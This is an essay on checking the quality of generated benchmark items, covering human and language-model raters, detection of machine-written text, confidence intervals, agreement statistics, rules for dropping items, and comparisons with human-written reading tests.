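Judges who compare two texts directly can also favor the exaggerated one. Doan and colleagues had a model rewrite users' messages in the voices of invented people, and used other models as judges. When one judge, Muse-Glimmer-30B, assessed messages one at a time, it accepted 94% of real messages and about 83% of rewrites as something a real person would type. When it compared real messages with rewrites, it preferred the rewrite in 51% of pairs and the real message in 27%. In the remaining pairs, its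 choice changed with the order of the two texts. The two tests used different messages and personas, so the change in format may not explain all of the reversal. But the rewrites contained greetings, slang and emoji several times as often as real messages, and Doan and colleagues conclude that the judges were rewarding casual typing rather than realism.

Whichever format a developer picks, an open follow-up question is useful and takes little effort to add. Clark and colleagues asked everyone who wasn't certain that a text was human-written what they would change to make it seem more human. A developer can learn what to fix from a rater's reply that the fisherman wouldn't say "signify", but not from a score of 2 alone.

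### Before or after the reveal

Raters need to know who wrote an item before they can judge its wording, so the HearsayBench survey asked about authenticity only after revealing the author.

But the reveal also changes how the text sounds. A rater who knows nothing about the fisherman finds it odd that he describes the stripe on a letter and not what the letter says. Once the rater learns that he can't read, the description makes sense. A rating after the reveal is the better measure of whether the text suits its author. But the tested model won't have the background either, and it may also treat the message as odd. The reveal could also lower the score if the rater now sees the stripe as a planted clue.

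A developer can ask for both ratings. The best order is probably a quick rating of fluency and plausibility, then the recovery question, the reveal, and the question about the author. If there are enough readers, a separate group should give the first rating, because people who are asked to work out what is going on may start to read every message as a puzzle.

### Why the ratings need real texts

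An average naturalness rating of 4.3 out of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing how the same people would rate real messages. The generated messages are clearly worse if real ones would get 4.8, but they may be more polished than what users type if real ones would get 3.9. To find out, the developer has to mix real texts in with the generated ones, in random order and without labels.

Clark and colleagues asked raters to judge stories written by people and by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The raters took about 64% of the GPT-3 stories for human work, but only about 60% of the stories that people had written. Without the second figure, the first would be misleading, because it could look as if GPT-3 had failed to pass as human in a third of cases.

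Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues (2026) included this kind of control in *Rent-a-RAG*. They developed a watermark that helps publishers detect when a chatbot service reuses their documents without paying. A language model paraphrases each sentence repeatedly, and a program keeps the paraphrases that best carry a secret statistical signal. To check that the result still reads well, they asked five volunteers to rate altered and original sentences from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. The altered sentences averaged 4.28 and the originals 4.34.

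The watermarked sentences scored 4.28 out of 5 and the originals scored 4.34, so almost all of the 0.72-point shortfall from a perfect score has nothing to do with the watermark. Without the originals' score, readers might have attributed the whole shortfall to the watermark.

The ratings were noisy, though. On the sentences that two people rated, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.40 for the altered versions and 0.32 for the originals. An average over all 120 ratings can still be useful because individual quirks partly cancel out, but each sentence had only one or two ratings, too few to judge reliably whether it sounds natural.

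The gap of 0.06 is also too small to interpret. The paper gives only averages, but if the ratings were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.8, which is a guess, the 95% margin of error for the gap would be about 0.2 points. The altered sentences could then be a quarter of a point worse than the originals, or slightly better. Goultiaev Tolstokorov and colleagues themselves treat the study only as a check that people's impressions don't contradict their automated judges.

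The originals also don't count as natural inputs, because they came from a synthetic collection of fictional articles. They show how paraphrasing changed the text, but not how either version compares with real writing.

The ideal control for a generated item is a real message of similar length, on a similar subject, from a similar person. If the subjects differ, raters may respond to the subject and not to the writing. If such messages are hard to find, real messages from similar people about other things are a reasonable substitute. For the fisherman, these could be questions that older people dictated to their phones. Their ratings would show how strict the raters are, but the messages wouldn't show how a man who can't read asks about a letter.

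### The PersonaFactory study

Doan and colleagues used real messages in only one part of their human study, and that part illustrates what the others lack. Their pipeline, PersonaFactory, takes existing conversations with chatbots and has a model rewrite the user's messages in the voice of an invented person. The request is supposed to stay the same while the spelling, punctuation, slang and sometimes the language change. For example, a formal request for a Python program becomes one that starts with "can u write".

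The raters were unpaid AI specialists who judged texts only in languages they knew well. By the time of the paper, the researchers had 11 completed forms in nine languages.

| Part | What raters judged | Rewritten messages | Real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does the rewrite keep the original meaning? | 3.94 out of 5 | Not included |
| B | Does the message match a described style without caricature? | 3.63 out of 5 | Not included |
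| C | Did a real person write it? | 59% judged human | 71% judged human |
| D | Is it plausible that a real speaker would write this? | 3.64 out of 5 | Not included |

Part D is the closest to a question about naturalness, and a fifth of its ratings were 1 or 2. That could mean that many rewrites sound wrong or that these raters are strict. There is no way to tell which, because they didn't rate any real messages on the same question.

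The raters in Part C also doubted many real messages, so the rewrites' 59% is better than it looks. It is 12 points below the figure for real messages, based on 44 judgements of rewrites and 41 of real messages. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 9 points in favour of the rewrites to 32 points in favour of the real messages. Overall, the raters were right 55% of the time, which is compatible with guessing.

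Part C also merged two of the four questions. The "yes" option described the text as authentic and readable as typical messages from real users. A rater who suspected that a model wrote a message but found it normal could reasonably have chosen "yes". Doan and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the 59% as a measure of how human the messages seem rather than how well people detect that a model wrote them.

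The averages also hide large differences between languages. In Part D, the English messages averaged 4.80 and the Greek ones 2.00. The low Greek ratings came from a few items with garbled Greek, stray foreign characters, invented cultural references or a style that didn't match its description. Most languages had only one rater, so some of the differences may reflect how strict that person was. But the Greek items did contain these faults, and a developer who looked only at the overall average of 3.64 would miss them.

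Doan and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories, to tell real messages from rewrites of those same messages. It was right 84.6% of the time. The rewrites therefore differ from real messages in ways that the human raters in Part C mostly didn't notice or couldn't use.

### Can readers tell who wrote a text?

Asking readers to tell generated texts from real ones can show that the generated texts are natural only if the readers would notice a difference, and many people wouldn't.

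Clark and colleagues had 780 online workers read five texts each and say whether a person or a machine had written them. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with the newer GPT-3. When explaining their answers, they commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on content. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, and others as a sign of a machine. Short training sessions raised accuracy to 55% at best.

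Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found a pattern in the mistakes people make when judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They showed 4,600 participants self-descriptions of the kind people post on job, dating and home-rental sites. Accuracy was between 50% and 52% in the three main experiments. Participants associated family stories and the word "I" with human authors, but generated profiles contained both just as often. They also took grammatical problems as a sign of AI, although these were more common in the human profiles.

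Jakesch and colleagues then selected generated profiles that had the features people associate with human writing. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

This should worry developers who select items by naturalness ratings. Suppose a developer generates ten versions of the fisherman's message and keeps the one that raters find most human. That version might mention his late wife twice and his grandchildren once. It would then be less like real messages, even though it would score higher than they do.

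More specific questions may help. Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group only whether a profile was nonsensical or repetitive. A simple rule based on their answers identified the author correctly 58.8% of the time, more often than people who judged authorship directly. The improvement is modest, but it is a reason to ask raters about particular faults as well as their overall impression.

Both studies used models from before ChatGPT, when few people had read much generated text. Experience seems to make a large difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had people judge 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by models from 2024. On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the generated articles as AI, but also about half of the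 human ones. Five people who frequently used the models for writing flagged 93% of the generated articles and about 4% of the human ones. The first group was nearly as confident as the second. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong once.

The frequent users recognised formulaic structures and words that the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed that human journalists repeat "says", whereas the models varied it with "notes" and "explains".

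These skills have limits. One of the five relied heavily on informality as a sign of a human author, and caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model at the time, and none when the model was told to sound more human. The experiment also included only five such people, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first strong performer. And a news article of several hundred words contains many more clues than a two-line request for help.

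Newer studies mostly find that people without this experience do poorly. Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and found no reliable difference between the scores for human-written and machine-written news. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about 98% of the texts were machine-written, so probably only around 50 judgements were of human-written ones.

Knowing the subject isn't enough to reliably tell generated text from human text either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such studies. In one, university lecturers correctly identified 57% of generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. In another, experienced reviewers of shoulder and elbow surgery papers had trouble telling generated abstracts from real ones.

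Machine-written text is easier to detect when nobody has tried to disguise it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for survey answers that participants had produced with a chatbot. They agreed fairly well with each other (alpha 0.72), but they accepted the answers of 11 participants whom automatic checks had flagged and suspected 6 whom the checks had not. The study attributes the raters' success mainly to participants making no effort to hide their use of a chatbot.

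People may also prefer the generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers identified the authorship of poems correctly 46.6% of the time and rated the generated poems higher for rhythm and beauty. People can therefore rate a text highly because they find it more pleasant than human writing, even if it doesn't resemble human writing.

### Choosing the raters

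The four questions require different raters. Any competent speaker of the language can judge fluency. To judge whether the fisherman's situation is plausible, a rater needs to know how people manage without being able to read. The best judge of his wording would be someone in his position, but that person couldn't fill in a written survey. The developer could interview such a person, or ask a teacher of adult literacy classes who has heard many of them talk.

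Frequent users of language models are the best choice for spotting generated text, but they may know nothing about the author's situation. Such a user might complain that version A sounds like a chatbot, although a researcher wrote it, and fail to notice that a man who can't read is quoting a letter. If a developer can afford two groups, a few frequent users can mark phrases typical of language models, and people who know the situation can judge the rest.

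Raters also get tired. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly called everything fake. The PersonaFactory forms had up to 40 items spread over four tasks. It seems sensible to begin with a few practice texts, keep sessions below 30 texts, and give each rater a different order so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same items.

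### Language models as raters

Language models can rate thousands of items cheaply, but they tend to give higher scores than people do. The automated judges in the watermark study gave the altered sentences nearly perfect average scores for naturalness, 4.96 from GPT-4o and 4.95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The volunteers gave their sample of these sentences an average of 4.28. When Gemini received both sentences of a pair and rated each one separately, its average for the altered sentences dropped to 4.39, so one model's scores can depend on how the developer asks for them.

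Doan and colleagues gave four newer models the texts from Part C of their study. The models judged 83% to 89% of the rewrites to be human-written, while the human raters judged 59% to be. The models were no better than people at telling rewrites from real messages. On a separate question about naturalness, the judge built into the pipeline accepted 99% of rewrites under every condition, so it can't help a developer choose between items.

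Models have rated test items leniently too. In *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items* (2025), Kim, Khalil and Shin had an expert and four OpenAI models review 18 generated items for seventh and eighth graders. On several parts of the items, the expert gave the lowest of three ratings 11% of the time, while the models rarely or never gave it. One model gave the answer choices of all 18 items the same score. The expert objected to vague jargon, to answers that appeared word for word in the passage, and to passages that presented one culture's view as universal. Because there was only one expert, part of the difference could be that person's strictness, but answers copied from the passage are a real fault.

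In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had three GPT models rate metaphors such as "Sarcasm is a knife". For comprehensibility, which the study defines as how suitable or natural an expression is, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.69 to 0.79, across only 48 English metaphors. The correlations were lower, from 0.20 to 0.65, for how familiar a metaphor is and how easily it evokes an image.

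These findings don't rule out the possibility that models score more generously than people. A correlation shows whether two raters put texts in a similar order, not whether they use the same standard. A model that rated every text exactly one point higher than people did would correlate perfectly with them and still approve items that they reject.

Models also do better when the differences are large. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024), in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, found that GPT-4 could reliably filter out implausible sentences such as "The shirt had been recently sharpened", but couldn't reliably tell whether two sensible sentences were equally plausible. Today's models may be better at this, but they also write better items, so the remaining faults are probably subtle, such as a man who can't read using the word "signify".

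How well models replace human raters varies widely from task to task. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with people on the 20 datasets of JUDGE-BENCH. In one dataset, people had rated how plausible a reply was in a telephone conversation. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.66 with the human average, compared with about 0.80 for an individual person. On ratings of conversations with a chatbot, its average correlation was only 0.22. Overall, the models agreed less with experts than with lay people, and less on machine-written text than on human-written text. Both findings count against using a model to replace informed readers of generated items.

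Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a model against human ratings for each new task. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, give similar advice for ratings of single words. They suggest collecting new human ratings that the model can't have seen in training, and using the agreement between people as the standard for the model. Even then, they would use a model's ratings only to supplement human ones.

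The sample should include real messages as well as generated items, so that the developer can check whether the model's ratings show the same gap between the two as people's ratings do. If people rate the real messages half a point higher and the model rates both the same, the model's ratings don't capture the difference the developer wanted to measure, even if they correlate well with people's ratings on the generated items.

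## Sample size, agreement and which items to drop

Readers usually check only a sample of the items, but the developer wants to draw a conclusion about the whole set. In HearsayBench, readers recovered the hidden content of 189 of 200 messages, or 94.5%. Another 200 messages written the same way would probably give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval shows how different it could reasonably be.

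### An interval for the recovery rate

The textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of items that readers recovered and n is the number of items. It works worst when p is close to 1, which is the result developers hope for. If readers recover 49 of 50 items, the interval runs up to 101.9%. If they recover all 50, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that no further item could fail. The interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the same failure for model scores near 0 or 1. The paper also considers two intervals designed for yes-or-no results, the Wilson interval and the Clopper-Pearson interval.

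The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed share unsurprising. Its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 189 of 200, p is 0.945 and z²/n is 0.0192. The centre of the interval is (0.945 + 0.0096)/1.0192 = 0.937, slightly below the observed share, and the limits lie 0.032 on either side. The interval therefore runs from about 90.4% to 96.9%. For the 69 of 80 messages that readers recovered in HearsayBench's first round, it runs from about 77.0% to 92.1%.

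The next table shows the interval for an observed recovery rate of 90%.

| Items checked | Items recovered | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| 400 | 360 | 86.7% to 92.6% |

Checking four times as many items makes the interval about half as wide. How many items a developer needs to check depends on the decision. Someone who would rewrite the whole set if the true rate were below 80% can stop after 180 successes out of 200, but not after 45 out of 50, because the true rate could still plausibly be below 80%.

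These intervals only account for chance differences in which items were sampled. If the survey gave readers extra cues or the scorer was lenient, a larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

### Several judgements from one reader

The formula treats the 200 results as independent, but results from the same person aren't. One reader may fail four good items in a row by answering every question in three vague words, while another who loves puzzles may recover four that nobody else could.

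A common correction divides the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per reader and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same reader. HearsayBench had 57 readers for 200 messages, so m is about 3.5 if each message had one reader. With ρ = 0.1, which is a guess, the 200 judgements are equivalent to about 160 independent ones, and the interval widens slightly, to between 89.8% and 97.1%. If five readers had read 40 messages each, the judgements would be equivalent to only about 41 independent ones at the same ρ, and the interval would run from 83.0% to 98.4%. HearsayBench therefore did well to use many readers with a few messages each rather than a few readers with many.

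ρ is hard to estimate from the survey itself. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual methods for grouped data give standard errors that are too small when groups are few. It also cites simulations of medical trials in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate this correlation well. A developer with only five readers should publish each reader's recovery rate, so that others can see whether one person caused most of the failures.

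Judgements can be grouped by instructions or by item, as well as by reader. A model may write 40 items from one set of instructions, and if the instructions are bad, all 40 may fail. When four readers judge the same 50 items, the developer has 200 judgements but still only a sample of 50 items.

### Kappa and alpha

When two people judge the same items, the simplest measure of agreement is the share on which they give the same verdict. This can be high just because almost every item passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

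κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept their own overall pass rate but gave verdicts at random. A negative kappa means they agree less often than chance would produce.

In two invented surveys, a pair of readers tries to recover the hidden content of 80 items.

| | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|
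| Both readers recover it | 66 | 74 |
| Neither recovers it | 8 | 0 |
| Only the first does | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second does | 3 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Chance agreement | 76.3% | 92.8% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | −0.04 |

In survey A, each reader succeeds on 69 of 80 items, or 86.25%. If their results were independent, both would succeed on 0.8625² = 74.4% of items and both would fail on 0.1375² = 1.9%, so they would agree on 76.3%. They actually agree on 92.5%, which gives a kappa of (0.925 − 0.763)/(1 − 0.763) = 0.68. When one reader fails, the other usually does too, so the failures depend partly on the items.

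In survey B, the two readers never failed on the same item. Their six failures could all be slips, and they don't help the developer find bad items. But the items in survey B are probably better than those in survey A, since each reader recovered 96% of them. A low kappa can mean that the readers are unreliable, or that there were hardly any bad items to agree on. The four counts let others judge which is more likely, so developers should publish them alongside kappa.

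Cohen's kappa is meant for two fixed raters who judge every item. In most reader surveys each person sees only a few items, and Krippendorff's alpha is more suitable. It is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Observed disagreement is the average over pairs of judgements on the same item, and expected disagreement is the average over pairs drawn from all the judgements, regardless of item. Alpha therefore works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. For naturalness ratings from 1 to 5, developers can measure disagreement as the squared difference, so a 4 and a 5 count as 1, and a 1 and a 5 count as 16. On the invented surveys, alpha is 0.69 and −0.03, almost the same as kappa, so it has the same weakness when nearly every item passes.

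### The counts behind HearsayBench's figures

All 11 of HearsayBench's failures seem to come from the first round, which would mean the second round had none. If the failures were scattered at random over the 200 messages, the chance of all 11 falling among the first 80 would be about 1 in 37,000. Either something changed between the rounds, or the two figures count different things.

The rise to 94.5% could come from better writing or more generous scoring, but Iranmanesh and colleagues may also have replaced messages that failed. If they dropped the 11 failures from the first round and added 131 new messages to the remaining 69 to reach 200, readers would have recovered 120 of the 131 new messages (91.6%) and 189 of all 211 messages they read (89.6%). The researchers may also have left out some uncertain answers, since they write that the confidence ratings allowed guesses to be "set aside".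 The paper doesn't say whether they did this before calculating the 94.5%.

The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. For the first round, the paper gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 for recovery and 0.68 for naturalness. But at most 28 of the 200 messages can have had a second reader, and no two readers can have shared more than four. The kappa for recovery might instead compare two scorers who graded the same free-text answers. That explanation fits naturalness less well, because readers picked one of four options, which left scorers nothing to interpret.

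If kappa is computed from 28 messages or fewer, it is very imprecise. If both readers fail on three of 28 messages and disagree on two others, one in each direction, kappa is 0.71. With one disagreement it is 0.84, and with three it is 0.60. A single message could therefore change kappa by more than 0.1, enough to affect how strong the agreement looks.

The naturalness rate of 89.7% can't be a share of all 80 messages, because 71 of 80 is 88.8% and 72 of 80 is 90.0%. The paper says the rate is "among rated prompts", so some messages in the first round apparently had no rating, but it doesn't say how many or why.

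None of this shows that the results are wrong, but settling the matter would require a table with a row for each reading, giving the message, an anonymous reader number, the round, the verdict and the confidence. The paper's data statement says each released entry contains the message, its scenario, the type of constraint and the places concerned, and does not mention readers' judgements. Until such a table is available, the 94.5% is best read as the paper's summary of a process that included some removals, and it does not show that the second round was perfect.

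### Rules for dropping items

After the survey, the developer has to decide which items to drop. Iranmanesh and colleagues removed a message if it scored 2 or below on sufficiency, if readers completely failed to recover its situation, if any confidence rating was below 3 out of 5, or if readers gave conflicting verdicts. Each kind of rule removes different items and changes the statistics differently. The next table shows the results of applying some of these rules to survey A.

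| Items dropped | Items left | Recovery rate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 86.3% | 92.5% | 0.68 |
| Those neither reader recovered | 72 | 95.8% | 91.7% | −0.04 |
| Those on which readers disagreed | 74 | 89.2% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Both kinds | 66 | 100% | 100% | Undefined |

Dropping the eight worst items, which both readers failed, improves the set, but kappa falls from 0.68 to −0.04 because those were the items they agreed were bad. Dropping only the items the readers disagreed on raises kappa to 1 but leaves the eight worst items in the set. If the developer applies both rules, the recovery rate is 100% whatever the quality of the original items, because every item that anyone failed has been removed. Someone who sees only the figures after removal can't tell whether they result from good items or from strict removal rules.

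The 100% recovery rate among the items that are kept would fall in a second survey. Suppose that 90% of items are good, and that a reader recovers a good item 95% of the time and a bad one 15% of the time. One reader checks each item, and the developer drops the failures. New readers would then recover 93.6% of the remaining items. About a third of the dropped items would be good ones on which the first reader slipped. When items are expensive to write, it makes sense to show a failed item to a second reader before discarding it.

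A rule that drops every item readers disagree on is also more likely to drop a good item when more readers check it. If readers wrongly fail 5% of good items, a good item has a 5% chance of a failed reading with one reader and about a 14% chance of at least one with three. Giving each item the same number of readers and following the majority avoids this. In HearsayBench, the disagreement rule could have applied to very few messages, because so few had two readers.

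Low confidence is the most doubtful reason to drop an item. Some cautious readers will rate their confidence at 2 even when their answer is right, and the items that make readers hesitate may be the ones that distinguish strong models from weak ones. If the developer drops them all, the test gets easier. Dropping items for low confidence also misses those that readers get wrong while feeling certain.

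The recovery rate also depends on how the developer counts unsure answers. Suppose readers answer 90 of 100 items confidently and get 85 of those right, then guess on the other 10 and get 4 right. The recovery rate is 89% if every answer counts, 94.4% if the developer leaves out the guesses, and 85% if guesses count as failures. All three methods are defensible, but the developer should choose one before seeing the answers.

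A report needs to give the number of items and the recovery rate before and after any removal, and the number of items that each rule removed. HearsayBench discarded 41 messages, including duplicates and ones that a language model flagged, but the paper doesn't give the number discarded for each reason.

The report should also give the tested models' scores on the set before and after items are dropped. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues found duplicated items, ambiguous wording and implausible answers in three tests of social reasoning, then scored the models again on cleaned subsets. If a model's score rises after cleaning, flawed items may have caused some of its earlier errors. But the cleaning may also have removed fair items that were merely hard, and readers can tell which happened only from the reasons for each removal.

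### Items nobody checked

Readers checked only half of HearsayBench's 400 messages, although Iranmanesh and colleagues called the whole dataset "human-verified" in an earlier abstract. In the later paper, they argue that the result applies to the whole set because the sample was random and the other messages came from the same process.

That argument is right if the sample was random, and it can even justify a narrower interval, because less remains unknown when the sample is a large part of a finite set. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) applies such a finite population correction to estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong from a re-checked subset. A simple version replaces the sample size n with n(N − 1)/(N − n), where N is the size of the whole set. For 200 out of 400 this gives 399, and the Wilson interval shrinks to between 91.8% and 96.3%. About 15 to 33 of the 400 messages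 would then fail, and since readers have already found 11 of them, roughly 4 to 22 weak messages would remain among the 200 that nobody read.

The correction applies only to statements about these 400 messages. A developer who wants to predict how the next 400 will do has to use the wider interval.

A developer can use a random sample to estimate how many weak items are left, but not to find all of them. The sample is also of little use for judging small groups within the set. Only three HearsayBench messages concern people held back by a lack of skills or literacy, so a random half would probably contain one or two of them. Even if readers recovered two out of two, the Wilson interval would run from 34% to 100%. A developer who cares about such a group has to check all of its items.

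A bigger problem is that messages from regions without a reader may have had no chance of being sampled. Suppose 150 of the 400 messages were set in such regions, and informed readers would have recovered only 75% of them. With 94.5% for the other 250, the rate for the whole set would be 87.2%, below the entire interval. No formula can correct for this, because the sample contains no information about those regions. The developer can either find readers for them or limit the claim to the regions the readers covered.

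### A ceiling for model scores

The recovery rate also helps to interpret the tested models' scores. Suppose each answer is simply right or wrong, and a share r of the items is recoverable from the text. A perfect model gets all of those right. On the remaining share, 1 − r, the text doesn't contain enough information, so the model can only guess, and it guesses right with probability g. Its expected score is

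r + (1 − r)g.

With r = 0.945 and four equally likely options (g = 0.25), the validated ceiling is 0.945 + 0.055 × 0.25 = 0.959, or 95.9%. This is the highest score that the reader check lets us attribute to inference and ordinary guessing. The Wilson interval for r, 90.4% to 96.9%, gives ceilings from 92.8% to 97.7%. If one model scores 96% and another 98%, the check can't show that the second is better at inferring hidden content. The second model may only be better at guessing what the person who wrote the key had in mind.

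The formula needs the share that readers recovered without help. If readers chose from the same four options as the model, some of their correct answers were guesses too, and their raw accuracy is already the ceiling. If models answer in their own words, g is close to zero and the ceiling is about r. HearsayBench grades responses from 1 to 5, so the 95.9% isn't a limit on its scores.

The ceiling assumes that an item is unrecoverable if readers failed to recover it, but they may have been tired or missed a clue that a model can use. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*, where a ceiling based on the original solutions would have been too low. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. When they went back to the experts who had contributed the problems, the experts found subtle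 errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, all of these answers were right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

The experts could settle a physics answer by redoing the calculation, but no calculation can show whether the girl with the twin brother is in Afghanistan. Whoever wrote the item decided where she is, and it remains unclear whether the text gives a reader enough to work that out. When a model matches a key that every informed reader missed, it may have made a better inference or seen the item in training. If the item was generated, the model may also share the associations of the model that wrote it.

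The one problem that Astra failed is closer to an item with hidden content. The contributor chose an equation, produced a curve from it, and asked for the equation behind the curve. Chandra and colleagues point out that whoever sets such a problem knows something the solver doesn't, and that the solution also relied on some play on the terms of the question. None of the five agents solved it. The team kept the problem because researchers do face puzzles like this, but failing it is weak evidence that an agent lacks skill.

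A developer can investigate the disputed items by showing new informed readers the text with several candidate answers, including the key, the model's answer and a few plausible wrong ones, without saying which is which. The readers then mark the words that support each answer. This is easier than recovering the content unaided, so the results shouldn't count toward the recovery rate, but they can show whether the model used a clue that the first readers missed. The developer should also include some items that the model was marked right on, because reviewing only the answers marked wrong can raise the model's score but never lower it.

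## Comparing generated items with tests written by people

Reviewers can confirm that generated items are solvable and sound natural, but they can't judge whether the items are as hard as ones a person would have written, or whether both kinds would rank models in the same order. A developer has to run models on both kinds and compare the scores to find out.

### How the comparison works

The developer starts from a test that people wrote and has a model write a second version using the same source texts, guidelines and answer format. People judge items from both versions without knowing which version each item came from. The developer then tests the same set of models on both versions.

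For each model, the developer subtracts its score on the human version from its score on the generated one. If this gap is about 10 points for every model, the generated version is easier but ranks the models correctly. If the gap is +10 for one model and −15 for another, the developer might choose a different model depending on which version they used.

Neither a difference in difficulty nor agreement on model rankings is enough to establish whether a generated test is valid. A human-written test can be hard because some of its answer keys are wrong, and a generated version without those errors would be both easier and better. A strong new model beats a weak old one on almost any test, so two tests of unrelated abilities may still rank a mixed group of models in the same order. Agreement is better evidence when the models are about equally strong overall.

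### Two reading tests, rebuilt by GPT-4 Turbo

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares generated items with items written by people for two reading comprehension tests, both based on Wikipedia passages.

CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negation implies. One passage says that a former president of Reed College composed the school song and it "is rarely heard today". The question is whether his estate would be earning noticeable royalties now if he had copyrighted the song. The answer is no, but the passage never mentions royalties, so the item resembles one with hidden content.

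Each CondaQA question comes with three edited versions of its passage. A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning, for example by using "seldom heard". A scope edit changes what the negation applies to, for example by saying that the song is popular now but was rarely heard in the composer's time. An affirmative edit removes the negation, for example by saying that the college still uses the song. A model that answers the question correctly for all four versions has probably understood the negation, whereas one that always says "no" will fail.

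DROP tests reasoning about quantities. One question asks how much more one painting sold for in 2007 than another sold for in 2008. A compositional edit adds a step, such as asking how much more a 2016 sale brought in than the other two sales combined. A temporal edit changes the order or the dates of events in the passage.

The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions and edits. The instructions given to human writers worked badly as prompts, and only 25% of the first CondaQA questions followed the guidelines. Gill and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into steps, generating several candidates and having the model filter out the bad ones. One of the three authors judged whether each item was valid, meaning it met the original guidelines.

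| What GPT-4 Turbo wrote | Valid in the larger sample |
|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 72.8% |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 96.5% |
| CondaQA scope edits | 88.6% |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 98.2% |
| DROP questions | 88.7% |
| DROP compositional edits | 65.0% |
| DROP temporal edits | 86.0% |

The author checked only 16 items at a time while improving a prompt, whereas the larger samples had about 100 items or more. All 16 DROP questions from the final prompt were valid, compared with 88.7% in the larger sample. These results are consistent, because the Wilson interval for 16 out of 16 starts at about 81%. Anyone who keeps changing a prompt until a small sample looks perfect will also tend to stop at a sample that overstates the share of valid questions.

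### Which version researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues then asked 16 language-technology researchers and doctoral students to imagine they were building a test. The participants saw pairs of questions or edits, one written by a person and one generated, in random order. They chose the one in each pair that better met the guidelines and marked any invalid questions or edits.

The judges accepted 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions and 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, they accepted 81.2% of the generated questions and 78.1% of the human-written ones. If the judges had seen only generated questions, a developer might have blamed the model for the CondaQA rejection rate of more than a third, even though the judges rejected a larger share of the published, human-written questions.

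The paper says that participants generally preferred the generated edits. In an earlier version of the paper, the percentages correspond to 31 comparisons for each kind of CondaQA item and 32 for each kind of DROP item. Excluding affirmative edits, whose percentages don't add up to 100, participants preferred the generated version in 47 comparisons and the human version in 44, which is close to even. The rest were ties. On DROP's compositional edits, participants preferred the human version by 11 to 6.

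The preference looks much stronger among generated items that both the participant and the author considered valid. In those comparisons, generated scope edits won 58% and lost 21%. But this filter removes the weak generated items and keeps the weak human ones, so it favours the model.

Gill and colleagues think the generated edits did well because they were simple and followed the guidelines closely. The human writers sometimes interpreted the guidelines loosely or added a flourish, and participants noticed these small departures when they saw the two versions side by side. A check that rewards following the guidelines can therefore penalize more inventive items.

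### Which version was harder

Before testing models, Gill and colleagues recruited 59 crowdworkers to answer the generated questions. The workers had to pass a screening with known answers. Gill and colleagues collected three answers for each question and kept the question if at least two agreed. The answer key therefore came from people, not from GPT-4 Turbo.

The next table shows scores for the five models in the earlier version of the paper. For CondaQA, the score is the percentage of bundles in which the model answered the question correctly for all four passages. For DROP, the score ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how well the words of the model's answer match those of the key.

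| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

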